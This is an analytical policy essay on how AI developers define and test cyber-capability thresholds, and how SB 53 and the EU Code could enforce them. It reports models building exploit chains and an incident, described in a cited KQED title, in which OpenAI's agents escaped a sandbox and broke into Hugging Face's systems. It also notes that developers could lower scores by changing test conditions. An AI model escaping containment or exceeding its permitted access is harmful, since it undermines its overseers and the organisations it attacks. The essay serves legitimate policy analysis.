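Fixed scores have other problems. The Forum warns that a model may have seen a benchmark's solutions during training, which would inflate its score. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards could also lower the score by changing the test conditions. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 55% with 16 attempts per task, the developer could allow only four attempts and report 45%. The definition would therefore have to specify the elicitation, including the number of attempts, as well as the score. A fixed score can also go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's models saturated one set of capture-the-flag tasks and then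 its harder replacement. These are strong objections to a permanent score on a single test, but weaker objections to a score that the developer sets for one year and then reviews.

### What the industry body concedes

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its February 2026 report, which draws on discussions among members, acknowledges that words such as "significant" are ambiguous, so each developer has to judge how much uplift is acceptable. The Forum warns that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare companies consistently, and suggests that they agree on what "significant" means.

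Several frameworks describe targets as "hardened" or refer to "best practices", but the Forum finds little agreement on what best practice in security is. The Forum also considers it unclear which combination of test results would show that a model had reached a threshold.

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two kinds of threshold: giving non-experts significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human intervention. But the consensus covers what to watch for, not how much of it is too much. Two companies could both have a threshold for helping non-experts, with one acting when non-experts succeed 10% more often and the other only when they succeed ten times as often.

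The Forum compares types of threshold and finds that the easiest to measure are not the best indicators of danger. Anyone with a developer's records can check how much computing power it used to train a model, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. Risk estimates address the danger directly but are hard to make reliably. Capability thresholds fall between the two, which is one reason most companies use them.

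### Definitions closer to a test

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. The table compares the framework's two cyber tiers with wording from Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026. An empty cell means the definition doesn't address the point.

| Definition | Attacker | Task | Success rate | Baseline |
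|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, tier 1 | The model | Challenges that take a median expert 8 hours | 50% | The cost of human experts |
| METR, tier 2 | The model | Challenges that take a median expert 40 hours | 50% | |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model | Taking over a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | | |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The model | Finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular software | "Reliable" | |
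| Amazon | A "moderately skilled" person | Finding and exploiting "new, high-value vulnerabilities" | | Public research and tools |
| Microsoft, Critical, first route | A "low-skilled" person | Finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities" | | |
| Microsoft, Critical, second route | A "well-resourced and expert" attacker | "Novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" | | |

METR's August and November 2025 drafts both include the eight-hour tier, and the November draft adds the 40-hour tier. METR doesn't recommend either tier as sufficient, and it writes in the November draft that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

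To apply the first tier, testers could time a group of experts on 100 challenges, each with a median time of about eight hours, and then run the model on them. If it solved 60, it would very probably be above the threshold, since a model with a true success rate of exactly half would solve 60 or more only about 3% of the time. If it solved 52, the testers could add more challenges until the answer was clear.

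Current models probably meet the eight-hour tier, since a median expert probably couldn't build Astra's browser exploit chain in a working day. But the tier requires a 50% success rate, which a single chain can't establish, and Astra's published averages fall on both sides of that mark. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios and on 42.4% of the ExploitGym challenges. If a median expert needed eight hours for the tasks in both sets, Astra would reach the tier on one and miss it on the other. METR's definition sets an exact pass mark but doesn't specify which challenges testers should use.

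The tier could overstate the danger if the challenges have no defenders, because a model that solves every challenge might still get caught in a real network. It could also understate the danger of a model that falls far below the 50% line. If a model succeeds at only 10% of its attempts but each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about $200 on average to succeed once, far less than a day of an expert's time costs. The tier also doesn't cover models that mainly help human attackers, and METR suggests that developers consider adding tiers for those.

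Meta gives two examples of best practice for the corporate network in its Cyber 1 threshold: installing every patch and using multi-factor login, which requires more than a password. A tester could build such a network, have outside specialists confirm that it met the standard, and see whether the model could take it over from start to finish. One clear success would be strong evidence that the model had reached Cyber 1, though Meta doesn't specify how large "corporate-scale" is or how much of the network the model must control.

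The Hugging Face break-in is the closest real case, though it involved no Meta model. OpenAI's agents got administrator-level access to a working company's systems, but a developer could argue that weaknesses in the company's defences meant its network fell short of best practice. The evidence on single models is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol took over a simulated company network with weak security, but never took over the one with antivirus software on every machine.

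A test of Cyber 1 could give a false alarm, because Meta's examples don't include staff who watch for intruders. It could also miss a serious danger. Many hospitals and small firms run old software, and a model could automate attacks on thousands of them without being able to take over a well-protected network.

It would be harder to deny that the best models meet Cyber 2. Claude Mythos Preview and Astra both found zero-days in popular browsers and turned them into working exploits. The word "reliable" still leaves room for argument, because the published results don't include a success rate for finding and exploiting new flaws in fully protected software.

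Amazon makes clear whom to test by describing a moderately skilled person as someone with, for example, an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Researchers could recruit 100 such people and give half of them the model. If one person without the model and 20 people with it found and exploited a valuable new flaw, few would deny that the uplift was "material", even though Amazon doesn't define the word. If the numbers were five and eight, researchers would need a definition to decide whether the uplift was material.

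Mythos Preview would probably have met this threshold in April 2026, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had obtained working exploits from it. But Amazon measures uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include other companies' AI models, an equally capable Amazon model released a year later might provide no uplift, and Amazon could conclude that the model was below the threshold. Students could also do well in the trial because the software was easy to break, so researchers would need to agree beforehand on what counts as "high-value".

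Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical, and describes the attacker at most of them. Its Critical level covers experts as well as beginners, which is unusual. The Forum finds that frameworks generally neglect highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. However, "meaningful uplift" is as vague as "material uplift", and the levels may not be in order of difficulty. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks. It reaches Critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, which could be easier than mounting a destructive attack. A trial could therefore show that a model met part of the Critical definition but not the High one.

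### Numbers for cost and risk

Google DeepMind's old threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, was also exact enough to test. But dangerous models could have stayed below it, because based on cost estimates by the company's researchers, even a model that wrote exploits perfectly would cut the cost by far less than tenfold.

A threshold could instead limit the estimated risk, for example by requiring safeguards if a model would double the losses from ransomware. Developers can't apply such a rule yet, because the estimates that Murray and colleagues collected differed so widely that a developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing whom to ask.

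### Committing to part of the answer in advance

A developer can make a verdict testable without defining every word, by naming one result that would be enough for "reached" and leaving all other cases to judgment. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI could have announced that a model would be Critical if it produced exploit chains against two fully updated browsers within three days and without hints. If a model had done this, a verdict of "not reached" would have been wrong. OpenAI could still have rated Astra Critical after it broke into one browser, because the rule would not have required two.

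This answers Anthropic's worry that preset tests may miss new dangers, but not its worry that they may be too strict. The biology section of METR's draft suggests a remedy. If a model does about as well on certain benchmarks as models that developers have already treated as dangerous, METR presumes that it has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. A cyber threshold could work the same way, letting the developer reject a misleading score only if it published evidence against it.

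A developer may want to keep its criterion secret before a test, either to avoid revealing which products it plans to attack or because it fears that engineers will train the model for the test. It could still commit to the criterion by writing it down, publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the document before testing, and releasing the document later. Anthropic has already used fingerprints for its unpublished reports of software flaws.

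Google DeepMind could make its alert threshold easier to check by publishing the results that trigger it and a dated record of every change to it. Readers would then know whether Google had moved the threshold before or after a model crossed it. Google's current promise to consider sharing information applies mainly at a later stage, when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. In that case, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities.

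Another option is to let outsiders decide. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers with relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. But the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if Anthropic redacts important information from a report on a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. A model's hacking ability alone doesn't trigger a review, and the reviewers can criticize Anthropic's decision but not overturn it. Google's framework is less specific. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google may involve outsiders "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information.

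Outside evaluators would also have to choose a reading of "many" or "hardened", but they wouldn't profit from the release, and one body could apply the same reading to every company. If it published its reasons, each decision would narrow how the wording could be read in the next, much as court rulings do with vague laws. Anthropic favours something like this in the long run, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

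### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), one of the Code's measures requires companies to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how those thresholds guide decisions. METR's notes on the Code add that companies should define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

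A threshold can be measurable without being numerical. Meta's refers to a corporate network and gives no numbers, but testers could build such a network and attack it. Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale" is much harder to call measurable, because no test of a model measures expected harm. OpenAI calls the tiers in its legal framework measurable, but they use much of the same vague wording as High and Critical.

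OpenAI may have another problem under the Code. According to METR's notes, a developer should have at least one tier beyond what its models can already do. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's legal framework is almost identical to Critical, so once Astra reached Critical, OpenAI needed a higher tier to follow this advice.

California's SB 53 is less demanding. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the law as requiring a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The thresholds don't have to be measurable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill sets no "particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

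The law lets the companies it covers decide how exact their own thresholds should be, although it uses numbers elsewhere. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, and it counts a risk as catastrophic above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Whether a state can enforce a vague threshold

California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep the wording of their frameworks loose, because the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own framework. If a company promises safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of eight-hour challenges, prosecutors can prove a breach from the test results, whereas a promise covering models that give "sufficient uplift" would require them to prove what "sufficient" means first. Developers' lawyers have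 probably noticed this incentive, but developers don't list it among their reasons for open wording, and there is no evidence that it motivated them.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how such a defence could work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and relied on a clarification it had published with the model. Its defence also depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it used indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. A prosecutor would have had to challenge both OpenAI's reading of the rule and its assessment of the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought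 the original wording wasn't ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A vague threshold is still enforceable in clear cases. If OpenAI announced that a model was Critical and released it with no safeguards, it could hardly defend itself by arguing about the meaning of "many". A court could also reject a reading that no reasonable person would accept. Since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, a company could be penalized for misreporting a test even if its threshold was too vague for anyone to show a breach.

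However, the state may not always learn of the evidence. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running in July 2026. The law therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, although the break-in was some of the best evidence so far of what its models could do outside a simulation.

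When California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, it relied on older and broader laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. As IBTimes UK describes them, neither claim depends on whether a model had reached High or Critical, so the state can argue that OpenAI tested dangerous agents carelessly without proving what "hardened" means. In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

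Some critics want the government to set the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to turn good industry practice into formal standards and hold companies to them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called in August 2026 for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish their test results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. Such an agency could decide what "sufficient" or "hardened" means before a company tests its next model, so the company could not choose its own reading afterwards.
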